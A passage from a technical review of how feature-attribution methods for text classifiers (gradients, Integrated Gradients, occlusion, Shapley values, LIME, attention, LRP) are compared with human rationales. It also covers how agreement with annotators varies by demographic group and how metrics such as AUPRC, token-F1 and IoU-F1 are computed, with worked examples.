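An SRA model trained on "randomly sampled" tokens has the highest IoU-F1 of any model on HateXplain, at 0.557. The paper's short definition doesn't make clear whether those tokens came from the whole post or only from words that annotators had marked, which would make the result less strange. If they came from the whole post, a high IoU-F1 must reflect something other than knowledge of what people mark.

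IoU-F1 and AUPRC have a correlation of 0.01 across the HateXplain configurations, compared with 0.35 on HateBRXplain. Each figure is based on only about ten configurations, and the HateXplain figure probably includes the doubtful rows. The weak correlation is still a reason to report both metrics.

*Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that softer references generally give better results, but the support is mixed for agreement with people. A soft SRA model has the best AUPRC and token-F1 on HateXplain, while the hard SRA model is best on all three agreement metrics for HateBRXplain. Soft marks may help more when annotators disagree more, as they do in HateXplain, and less when there are only two annotators, because each word can then have only three values (0, 0.5 and 1).

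### Whose marks the models match

Combining marks also loses the information about who made them. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected new rationales from Black, Latino and white annotators, following the US-style categories of the recruitment site Prolific. They divided each of these groups into people under 36 and people over 37, which made six groups. The 744 annotators worked on 1,243 texts from two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and DynaSent (customer reviews), and from CoS-E, the dataset of everyday-knowledge questions. One person from each group annotated each text.

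Annotators chose their own labels before marking words, since a label supplied by the researchers might suit some groups better than others. Jakobsen and colleagues then compared rationales only on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label, because a difference in marked words could otherwise reflect a difference in labels. This left 522 texts, or 42% of the total, and excluded the texts on which the groups' reasoning may have differed most.

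The researchers compared the words annotators marked with word scores from 16 models related to BERT, all from 2023 or earlier, using two attribution methods. Attention rollout follows attention weights through the network's layers to estimate how much each word contributes to the result. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the words. Agreement was generally highest with older and white annotators. On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better in every ethnic group, except for white annotators on SST-2, where they matched younger annotators better. There were no large group differences on CoS-E.

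Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the models learned language more typical of some age groups. The length of the rationales offers a simpler explanation. For each group, they selected as many of a model's top words as that group marked on average. If a group marks more words, both sets are larger, and even random words overlap more. These are the groups' average rationale densities:

| Group | DynaSent, older | DynaSent, younger | SST-2, older | SST-2, younger |
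|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| White | 34.7% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% |

Older annotators marked more words in every pair except white annotators on SST-2, which is also the exception in the agreement results. Differences in how many words people marked could plausibly account for gaps of the size observed. Randomly chosen words would get a token-F1 roughly equal to the share of words marked, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.076 between young Black and young white annotators on SST-2. That is larger than the average gap of 0.054 between the best- and worst-matched groups under LRP.

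These densities cover all annotated texts, not just the 522 in the comparison, so they can't prove that length explains the gaps. Groups may also differ in which words they choose. Separating the effects of length and word choice would require subtracting each group's chance level before comparing the groups.

Average token-F1 under LRP was 0.29, about what the same calculation gives for random words at these densities. However, about a quarter of the texts reached the IoU-F1 threshold, which random words would rarely do in a sentence of ordinary length. The models seem to have matched people well on some texts and badly on others.

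The attribution method also affected a conclusion about model size. Under attention rollout, agreement fell with model size on all three datasets. Under LRP, it fell significantly only on DynaSent and rose significantly on CoS-E. On CoS-E, the two methods would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger models reason more like people, even with the same models, texts and human marks. Larger models predicted labels somewhat better, but neither method showed that they treated the groups more equally.

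### Gaps between the groups that posts target

A later study, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, examines the people attacked in HateXplain posts rather than the annotators. It averages AUPRC over the posts about each of eight target groups and measures unfairness as the difference between the best and worst groups' averages.

For BERT with integrated gradients, agreement ranged from 0.47 on posts about refugees to 0.58 on posts about women. The gap is 0.11, although the paper's summary gives 0.08. With SHAP, which estimates a word's average contribution over combinations of words, agreement was lowest on posts about Jewish people, at 0.37, and third-highest on posts about refugees, at 0.43. Which group has the lowest agreement therefore depends on the attribution method, as the effect of model size did for Jakobsen and colleagues.

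The SHAP result is much less certain. The study scored 26,721 rows with integrated gradients but only 1,400 with SHAP, and the SHAP differences between groups were not statistically significant for any model. Refugees account for about 5% of the full evaluation set, so a proportional SHAP sample would contain only about 65 rows about them. Posts that target several groups also appear more than once, so the rows are not all independent.

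Training can narrow the measured gap. The study added a second network that predicts the target group from the classifier's internal representation, and trained the classifier to make that prediction harder. For RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, this reduced the gap measured with integrated gradients from 0.058 to 0.036. Training on human rationales alone reduced it only to 0.052, although it raised overall agreement more. But AUPRC rises with the share of marked words, so a gap may partly reflect longer rationales for some groups, as in the data of Jakobsen and colleagues.

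### Whether subjective tasks have a correct rationale

Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, argue that human rationales are a doubtful ground truth for contested concepts such as sexism and hate speech. (The first author is not the Sen whose sentiment instructions Sullivan and colleagues tested.) Annotators judge such texts partly from their own experience, so a disagreement may reflect a real difference in how people understand the concept. Sen and colleagues expect explanations of a classifier for moral values to overlap less with human rationales than explanations of a sentiment classifier, because moral values are more subjective and harder to tie to particular words. The explanations of the moral values classifier would then score lower even if they were equally good.

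Like Tan, they also doubt that human marks are a fair standard for systems meant to find patterns that people have missed.

Sen and colleagues consider some rationales better than others. For the sentence "women are terrible drivers", they consider "women" and "terrible drivers" a sound rationale for the label "sexist". Marking only "terrible" misses the generalisation about women. If some rationales are better than others even in a subjective task, annotators can make mistakes, and a reference that preserves all disagreement will include those mistakes.

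These datasets mostly lack the evidence needed to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. Sen and colleagues ask whether the same person would give the same explanation twice. If people changed their marks from one week to the next as much as they differ from each other, an alpha of 0.49 would mostly reflect noise, and combining annotators would be a sensible way to remove it, but if each person's marks stayed stable, majority vote would discard real differences of opinion.

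People also disagree when they rate explanations directly. In a small evaluation for *Disagreeing Rationales*, five people saw the same highlighted words in a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts. Their plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. The paper uses this post to illustrate strong disagreement, but on another post four of the five raters gave the same score.

Annotator disagreement can change how two attribution methods rank, even on the same classifier and texts, if one method tends to find the words everyone marks and the other finds words that only some people mark. Scoring each method against each annotator separately would reveal this, and the agreement between annotators would show how high a score one person could reach against another.

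## Computing word scores with gradients, occlusion and LIME

The word scores that researchers compare with human marks depend on choices made in computing them. An attribution method estimates how the classifier's output would change if a word were different or absent, and there are many ways to make a word absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between methods to five choices: how to define a missing word, what reference input to compare the text with, what path to follow between the two, which altered copies of the text to try, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions, so a list of scores means little without an account of how it was computed.

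### Saliency and input×gradient

A neural network first turns each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the standard BERT). Write eₜ for the embedding of word t and F for the output to be explained, such as the score for "positive". The gradient gₜ = ∂F/∂eₜ has one component for each number in the embedding and gives the slope of the output in that direction. For a small change Δ to the embedding,

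F(eₜ + Δ) ≈ F(eₜ) + gₜ · Δ.

Saliency is the size of the gradient, usually its L2 norm:

saliency(t) = ‖gₜ‖ = √(Σₖ gₜₖ²).

Computing gradient scores for all the words takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to the embeddings. These scores are never negative because they measure how sensitive the output is to each word and ignore the direction of the effect. In "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight", "drags" and "delight" can both score high for the label "positive", while a person justifying that label would mark only "delight".

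Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

input×gradient(t) = eₜ · gₜ = Σₖ eₜₖ gₜₖ.

Gradient-times-input estimates how much the output would fall if a word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The score can be positive or negative, so "drags" should get a negative score if the output measures positive sentiment. For the same slope, a word with larger numbers in its embedding gets a larger score, although the size of those numbers is unrelated to the reasons a reader would give.

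Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared the words that six methods select. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI and took the four highest-scoring tokens of each sentence pair. They examined 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", in which both saliency and input×gradient had selected at least one word. Saliency selected the noun in 99% of them, and in almost half of those cases input×gradient selected the determiner ("the" or "a"). Human annotators' choices of word class were close to saliency's.

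The multiplication may not be the only cause. The saliency scores in this experiment appear to have had no negative values, while the input×gradient scores did, so the two methods also differed in how they reduced many components to one score.

### Reducing a vector to one score

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and a gradient method returned these components for two words:

| Word | Components | Mean | L2 norm |
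|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The mean puts B first. The L2 norm puts A first, with a score seven times as high.

Atanasova and colleagues tested both versions of each gradient method and found that the mean versions generally agreed less with human marks. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. Cancellation between positive and negative components seems a better explanation. Dividing by the number of components can't change how the words rank, because every word has the same number, but adding 0.9 and −0.8 removes nearly all of A's score.

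Results for saliency support this. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that their software returns absolute values for saliency before any averaging. Word A then gets a mean of 0.6 and B gets 0.1, the same order as under the L2 norm. The two versions of saliency performed almost identically in their tests. Guided backpropagation alters gradients only at ReLU units, which BERT's layers don't use, so for BERT it should return the ordinary gradient with its signs intact. Its agreement with people matched saliency's under the L2 norm but was far lower under the mean.

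When a word's positive and negative components cancel, the resulting low score may be correct. For input×gradient, the sum of the components estimates the effect of shrinking the word's embedding to zero, and the mean is that sum divided by a constant. If the components cancel, the estimated effect is small. The L2 norm of the same components can't be interpreted this way, so better agreement with people doesn't make it a better estimate of the word's contribution.

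The name "input×gradient" covers all of these versions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) uses the signed sum, Atanasova and colleagues use the mean and the L2 norm, and *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the absolute value of the sum.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the output only near the actual text. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) note that the simple gradient therefore underestimates the importance of inputs that have already pushed part of the network to its limit. For example, suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the amount of praise rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If a review contains 2 units of praise, the slope there is zero, so saliency and input×gradient both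 give the praise a score of zero, even though it produced the whole output.

Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input e′ to the real input e:

IGₜₖ = (eₜₖ − e′ₜₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eₜₖ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In practice, software computes the gradient at several points along the line, averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. *More Than Words* (2021) notes that more points give a better approximation. With the exact integral, the scores of all words add up to F(e) − F(e′), a property called completeness.

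The baseline should represent a text without information, but no such text exists. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four substitutes for the words: zeros, the mask token from BERT's training, the padding token used to fill up short texts, and the average of all embeddings. It recommends a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the word scores add up to the output itself. If the classifier gives the running example a probability of 0.93 and the baseline 0.50, the scores add up to 0.43. If it gives a baseline of padding tokens 0.90, they add up to only 0.03, and the explanation leaves out most of the reason for the prediction.

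The straight-line path is also a choice, and most points on it don't correspond to actual words, so the classifier was not trained on anything like them. Two variants use different paths. Discretized IG follows one better suited to word embeddings, while Sequential IG keeps the rest of the sentence intact and moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding.

In Kamp and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the top four tokens under Integrated Gradients were punctuation and about 40% were stop words. The punctuation is hard to explain as a shortcut the classifier uses, because nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the method may pick up the approximate location of an important word instead of the word itself. If so, a high score for the full stop after "delight" might contain some information about the classifier, but it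 would count as an error when compared with human marks.

### Occlusion, Shapley sampling and redundant words

Occlusion replaces one word and measures the change in output:

occlusion(t) = F(x) − F(x with word t replaced).

For occlusion, Atanasova and colleagues replaced each word with zero. The method requires n + 1 runs of the classifier for a text of n words. Unlike a gradient, it measures an actual change in the classifier's output, but only for the removal of single words.

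Removing one word at a time can understate the importance of words that provide the same evidence. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "delightful", and the probability of "positive" is 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with either one and 0.40 with neither. Removing either word alone lowers the output by only 0.01. If removing "the" makes the sentence odd enough to lower the output by 0.02, "the" ranks above both, although a person would mark the two words of praise. Occlusion gives higher scores to words that nothing else in the text can replace, which is a problem for long film reviews because they tend to repeat their verdict.

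Shapley values deal with this by adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each word contributes when it arrives:

φₜ = average over orders of [F(words before t, and t) − F(words before t)].

Two words can be added in two orders. In either order, the first word raises the output from 0.40 to 0.94, a contribution of 0.54, and the second adds 0.01. Each word comes first once, so each gets a score of (0.54 + 0.01)/2 = 0.275. The two scores add up to 0.55, the full difference between the outputs with both words and with neither, while the occlusion scores add up to 0.02.

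Negation can favour occlusion instead. Suppose the model's output is 0.8 for "not bad", 0.1 for "bad", 0.3 for "not" and 0.5 for neither. Occlusion gives "not" 0.7 and "bad" 0.5, so both look important, as they would to a reader. The Shapley value of "not" is 0.25, but that of "bad" is only 0.05, because "bad" lowers the output by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.5 when added to "not", and the Shapley value averages the two effects.

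Computing exact Shapley values requires 1,024 combinations of words for a ten-word sentence and over a billion for a 30-word sentence. Shapley sampling estimates the values from a limited number of random word orders. For BERT on the film reviews, Atanasova and colleagues found that it still took roughly 4,500 times as much computation as saliency.

The calculation also needs an output for fragments in which most words are missing. Sarpong and Commey describe three ways to define it: filling the gaps with a fixed reference, averaging the output over fillings drawn from a reference distribution regardless of the remaining words, or averaging it over texts that fit the remaining words. The second and third give the same result only if the words are independent, and words in a sentence are not. Two programs can therefore both compute "Shapley values" correctly and return different scores.

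### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Lopardo and colleagues describe the procedure for a text with d distinct words:

1. Pick a number between 1 and d at random, and then pick that many distinct words at random.
2. Replace every occurrence of those words with a token that stands for an unknown word.
3. Run the classifier on the altered copy, and repeat the first steps for many copies.
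4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present.

The last step chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (F(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖².

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is present in copy i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. Copy i has weight πᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2ν²), where dᵢ is the cosine distance between the copy's list of zeros and ones and a list of ones, and ν controls how quickly the weight falls as dᵢ grows. The score of word j is βⱼ.

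LIME handles the redundancy example about as well as Shapley values do. If the review also has eight neutral words, and the fit uses many equally weighted copies and no penalty, "superb" and "delightful" each get about 0.28 and each neutral word gets less than 0.01.

The average copy lacks about half of the words, so the coefficients mostly describe each word's effect when many others are missing. Words with strong sentiment of their own still score highly, while a word like "but" does not, because it matters only through the clauses around it. The linear model also has one coefficient per word, so it cannot express that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", whereas an annotator can mark the whole phrase.

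Repeated words cause another mismatch. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so both instances of "great" in a review get the same score, even if an annotator marked only one of them, as in the example from Wiegreffe and Marasović.

The replacement token also affects the scores. Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for LIME's scores on a network with a single attention layer. A word's score is close to zero when the network treats the word much as it treats the replacement token. The scores are therefore relative to that token, and using a mask token or deleting the word could change them. The formula doesn't apply directly to deeper networks, but their scores also depend on what replaces the removed word.

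The number of copies determines how stable the scores are. A thousand copies are plenty for a text with ten distinct words, but for a review with 300 they give only about three observations per coefficient, so another random draw may change how the words rank.

### Fluent alternatives in LIME-LLM

The classifier was trained on normal text, so LIME's copies with deleted words may produce misleading outputs. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", and the classifier's output for this fragment may be a poor guide to how it processes full sentences. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear model but uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text.

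Their program first chooses which words to hide. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, must fill the gaps with new text and leave all other words unchanged. Half of the new sentences should keep the classifier's predicted label and half should change it. If "real" and "delight" are hidden in the running example, a label-preserving version might end in "a true pleasure" and a label-changing one in "a total disappointment". The classifier then scores every new sentence, and the linear model predicts those scores from which original words remain. Each sentence's weight is the average of two measures of its similarity to the original, one based on shared words and one on meaning.

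Each choice of hidden words produces exactly one sentence. Mihaila and colleagues contrast this with LLiMe, a 2025 method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so the linear model cannot separate their effects.

LIME-LLM uses only 20 new sentences per text, all written in response to a single prompt. For a text of more than 20 words, the linear model has more coefficients than observations, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and the penalty on large coefficients determines which one is chosen.

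A more serious concern is that the language model's assumptions about the task may affect the scores. For the label-changing sentences, the program preferentially hides words it already treats as important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms. These words therefore tend to be missing from the sentences written to change the prediction, which should raise their coefficients. If a classifier relies on "but", the scores might show this less clearly, because the program is less likely to hide it.

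Mihaila and colleagues also refined the prompt's dataset descriptions on development examples with marked rationales, some from people and some from Claude. LIME-LLM agrees with people better than standard LIME does, but because its prompt drew partly on human marks, the improvement is hard to attribute entirely to a more accurate account of the classifier.

Fluent replacements also complicate word-level comparison. Mihaila and colleagues observe that filling gaps naturally often means changing a whole phrase, which spreads importance over its words. If human annotators marked only "delight", the score given to "real" then lowers the measured agreement. Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on short texts and BERT classifiers, so its behaviour on full-length reviews is unknown.

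### Attention weights and layer-wise relevance propagation

Attention weights need no extra calculation, because BERT computes them anyway. Each layer has several attention heads with their own positive weights, so researchers average the heads' weights or take the maximum to get one score per word. This ignores what the network does afterwards, when later weights can reverse or remove the information's effect. In a sentence that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, both attention versions ranked "popular" first, while all the other methods ranked a different word first. Only LIME and input×gradient showed that "questionable" counted against the positive label. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers but ignores everything else in the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the rest of the network, and its rule for dividing the output score is meant to preserve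 the total at every layer. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of LRP is equivalent to input×gradient for ReLU networks without constant terms.

Attention scores often depend little on the label being explained. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared word rankings across classes and found that raw attention, rollout and a partial version of LRP ranked words in almost the same order whichever class was being explained. These methods would give nearly the same ranking for "positive" and "negative", whereas annotators would mark "delight" for the first and "drags" for the second.

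### Settings that change the scores

Researchers have to decide which class to explain. Atanasova and colleagues chose the correct label, while other studies explain the predicted one, but the two differ only for misclassified texts. Zaman and Belinkov compared word scores computed from the predicted class's score with those computed from the loss, a measure of error that falls as the probability of the correct label rises. Using the loss barely changed saliency's agreement with people but lowered agreement for occlusion and Shapley sampling.

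Word scores also depend on whether F is a probability or the raw class score from which the network calculates it. A word that raises the raw scores of "positive" and "negative" equally looks important if F is the raw score for "positive", even though it does not change the probability of either class.

The sign of a score matters when annotators mark only evidence for the label. Suppose the scores are 0.6 for "delight", −0.4 for "drags", 0.2 for "real", 0.1 for "acting" and zero for the rest. The top three words by signed score are "delight", "real" and "acting", which match the human rationale exactly. Ranking by absolute value puts "drags" second and pushes "acting" out of the top three. The signed ranking is closer to the annotators' task because it orders words by how much they supported the label, rather than by how much they influenced the classifier in either direction.

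BERT-like models also split less common words into pieces, while people mark whole words. One sentence used by Kamp and colleagues contains "unloading", which becomes "un" and "loading". If the pieces score 0.3 and 0.1 and the word "ships" scores 0.25, adding the pieces puts "unloading" first with 0.4, while averaging them puts it second with 0.2. Adding favours words split into many pieces, such as rare names. The model also inserts markers at the start and end of a text, which receive scores too. Researchers have to remove them before the comparison because no annotator could have selected them.

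The same method name can refer to different calculations. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, uses "SHAP" to mean Partition SHAP, one way of approximating Shapley values. Other studies use gradient-based approximations, which can disagree sharply with each other.

### How weakly the methods correlate

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, using two sentiment datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients and three related methods, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values with Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP approximates them with DeepLIFT. Neely and colleagues trained two classifiers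 three times each: DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions. They then explained each classifier's predictions for 500 test texts per dataset, using padding tokens as the baseline and 1,000 altered copies of each text for LIME.

They measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank all words in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if opposite. The table covers one sentiment dataset (SST-2) and one dataset of sentence pairs (SNLI, the source of e-SNLI). "Attention" means rollout for DistilBERT and raw weights for the BiLSTM.

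| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

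A tau of 0.05 means that two methods put about 52 or 53 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. For DistilBERT, only methods that share most of their calculation were even moderately correlated. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same Shapley values, yet their rankings for DistilBERT were almost unrelated. Correlations were much higher for the BiLSTM on SST-2, so disagreement depends on the classifier and task as well as the methods. Both classifiers are old, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

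Kendall's tau probably exaggerates the disagreement between methods that matters for human rationales, because it gives the order of "the" and "is" as much weight as the order of "delight" and "drags". For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", almost all methods highlighted "technically", but their average tau was 0.01. Two methods can both rank the words people marked near the top, even if their scores correlate weakly over the whole text.

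Kamp and colleagues tested whether methods at least select the same phrases. On a scale from 0.5 for no shared selections to 1 for identical ones, pairs of methods averaged 0.61 for single tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Random selections scored 0.54 and 0.57, which suggests that methods agree more on phrases than on words. But the random selections were based on four tokens per text, while the methods could select a varying and usually larger number. When Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's own scores and applied the same selection rule, chance agreement rose to between 0.56 and 0.60 for tokens and between 0.64 and 0.69 for phrases. Relative to these chance levels, agreement is hardly stronger for phrases than for words.

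Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, since none of those methods is an established reference. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit their intuition for the task. That check measures plausibility, so it can't show which of the conflicting rankings describes DistilBERT correctly.

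## Scoring the overlap, with a worked example

Suppose two attribution methods explain the label "positive" for "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight", in which the annotator marked "acting", "real" and "delight". From the highest score down, the methods rank the words as follows:

- Method A: "delight", "drags", "real", "acting", then the rest.
- Method B: "real", "delight", "but", "drags", "acting", then the rest.

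Method B's two highest-ranked words are both marked, but method A's top four include all three marked words. Which method agrees better with the annotator depends on the measure. Some measures score the whole ranking, while others first reduce it to a set of selected words.

### Average precision

Precision at a given rank is the share of words down to that rank that the annotator marked. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, defines average precision (AP) as the mean of these precisions at the ranks where marked words appear:

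AP = (1/R) Σᵢ (i / rᵢ),

where R is the number of marked words and rᵢ is the rank of the i-th marked word from the top. Method A has marked words at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and method B at ranks 1, 2 and 5:

AP(A) = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81

AP(B) = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87

Mean average precision (MAP) is the average of these scores over all texts in a dataset.

B scores higher on AP because AP gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. Another common measure, ROC AUC, is the share of pairs of one marked and one unmarked word in which the marked word ranks higher. Both methods get 19 of the 21 pairs right, so both score 0.90. A's single mistake at rank 2 lowers its AP more than B's mistakes lower B's, because it reduces the precision at both marked words below it.

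### Two ways to compute the area under a curve

Many papers report AUPRC instead of AP. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of marked words found so far. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, writes AUPRC as a sum of rectangles, which equals AP. Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which can give results that are too optimistic, according to the documentation for *average_precision_score* in the Python library scikit-learn.

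The source code of ferret, a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, joins points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines. In the example, this lowers both scores slightly, to 0.76 for A and 0.85 for B, and their order stays the same. Tied scores cause a larger problem. A useless method that gives all ten words the same score has an AP of 0.30, the share of marked words, but a straight-line area of 0.65, because the line runs from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.30 at full recall. Ferret also has an option that sets negative scores to zero, which creates more ties.

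*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compares ten tools on biological data. For a single classifier of blood cells, the tools returned six different values between 0.416 and 0.684. In a prediction contest with 13 teams, one team came first or last depending on the tool. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers name the tool, its version and the method it uses to join the points on the precision-recall curve.

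AP also needs a yes-or-no mark for each word. *Disagreeing Rationales* adapts AUPRC to soft rationales by setting each word's degree of relevance to the share of annotators who marked it. A score computed this way isn't directly comparable with one based on a majority vote.

### Cutting the ranking to k words

Users usually see a few highlighted words instead of a full ranking. To score such highlights, researchers select the k highest-scoring words and compare them with the R marked words. If h words are in both sets, precision is h/k and recall is h/R. Token-F1 is their harmonic mean, and intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared words by all words in either set:

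token-F1 = 2h/(k + R)

IoU = h/(k + R − h)

| k | Token-F1, A | Token-F1, B | IoU, A | IoU, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Method B scores twice as high as method A at k = 2, the two tie at k = 3, and A scores much higher at k = 4. The classifier, word scores and human marks are the same in every row.

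Token-F1 and IoU always rank two methods the same way on a single text, because token-F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Their averages over many texts can rank the methods differently. Ferret can average the F1 scores of the individual texts (the macro average) or compute F1 from the pooled counts of all texts (the micro average). Suppose a method selects one word in a tweet, which is the only marked word, and nine words in a review, none of which are among its nine marked words. The macro average is 0.50 and the micro average is 0.10, because the review contributes nine times as many words to the pooled counts.

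### Several measures called IoU-F1

IoU-F1 adds a threshold, so only large enough overlaps count. In the version DeYoung and colleagues introduced, the units are spans of adjacent words. A selected span counts as a match if its IoU with a marked span is more than 0.5, and F1 is calculated from these matches. The marked spans in the example are "acting" and "real delight". At k = 2, method B selects the span "real delight", which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an IoU-F1 of 0.67. Method A selects "drags" and "delight". It scores 0 because "drags" overlaps neither marked span and "delight" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with "real delight", which isn't above the threshold.

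A simpler version counts each whole text as matched or unmatched, and the result again depends on the exact wording of the threshold. At k = 3, both methods have an IoU of exactly 0.50, so the text counts as matched for both if the rule is "at least 0.5" and for neither if it is "more than 0.5".

Other papers use the name IoU-F1 for measures without a threshold. *Disagreeing Rationales* defines it as 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which equals token-F1 for a single text, although the paper reports different values for the two. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* reports plain IoU as "IOU-F1". It first selects every word whose score is at least the median for its text, which is about half of the words, however few the annotators marked. In HateXplain, where annotators marked about 23% of a post, even a perfect ranking would have an IoU of about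 0.46 on a typical post. IoU-F1 values from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even on the same dataset.

### Choosing the cut-off

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list the cut-offs that earlier attribution studies used to select words. Some studies took the top one or two words, and others took the top five, six, ten or eleven. One study instead selected every word with a score above 0.1, but scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so this rule selects too few words from long texts.

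Kamp and colleagues tested the effect of k on e-SNLI with a DistilBERT classifier and six attribution methods. Agreement with people generally rose with k. LIME and Partition SHAP already agreed with people relatively well at small values of k, while the gradient-based methods needed larger values to reach similar agreement. A study that used only a small k would therefore favour LIME and Partition SHAP more than a study that used a larger k.

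Setting k to the number of words the annotator marked in each text makes precision, recall and F1 equal, but it gives the method information that nobody has when explaining a new text. In the example, this sets k to 3, where the methods tie, and hides their differences at lower and higher k. Setting k to the dataset average avoids using each text's own marks but fits individual texts badly. Annotators highlighted an average of about four words per e-SNLI example, with a standard deviation of three. If k is 4 and an annotator marked only one word, token-F1 can't exceed 0.40, even for a method that ranks that word first.

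Kamp and colleagues propose choosing k from the attribution scores. Their rule selects every word that scores higher than both neighbours and higher than the average for the text. With this rule, LIME, Partition SHAP and saliency lost their advantage over the other methods, mainly because Integrated Gradients and input×gradient improved.

Part of that improvement may come from selecting more words. The rule selected an average of 7.3 words for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP, and agreement tends to rise with k even when the extra words are unimportant. Kamp and colleagues made this point themselves in their 2024 paper. The rule also has trouble with phrases. If "delight" scores higher than "real", the rule can't select "real", however high its score, so it can't reproduce the annotator's "real delight".

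### Reversals in published comparisons

*Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (Jørgensen, Caccavale et al., 2022) compared SHAP and LIME on 250 film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian. Annotators highlighted passages and ranked up to five words by importance. SHAP scored higher than LIME on ROC AUC (68.5% against 66.0%) but lower on rank-biased overlap (49.5% against 51.1%).

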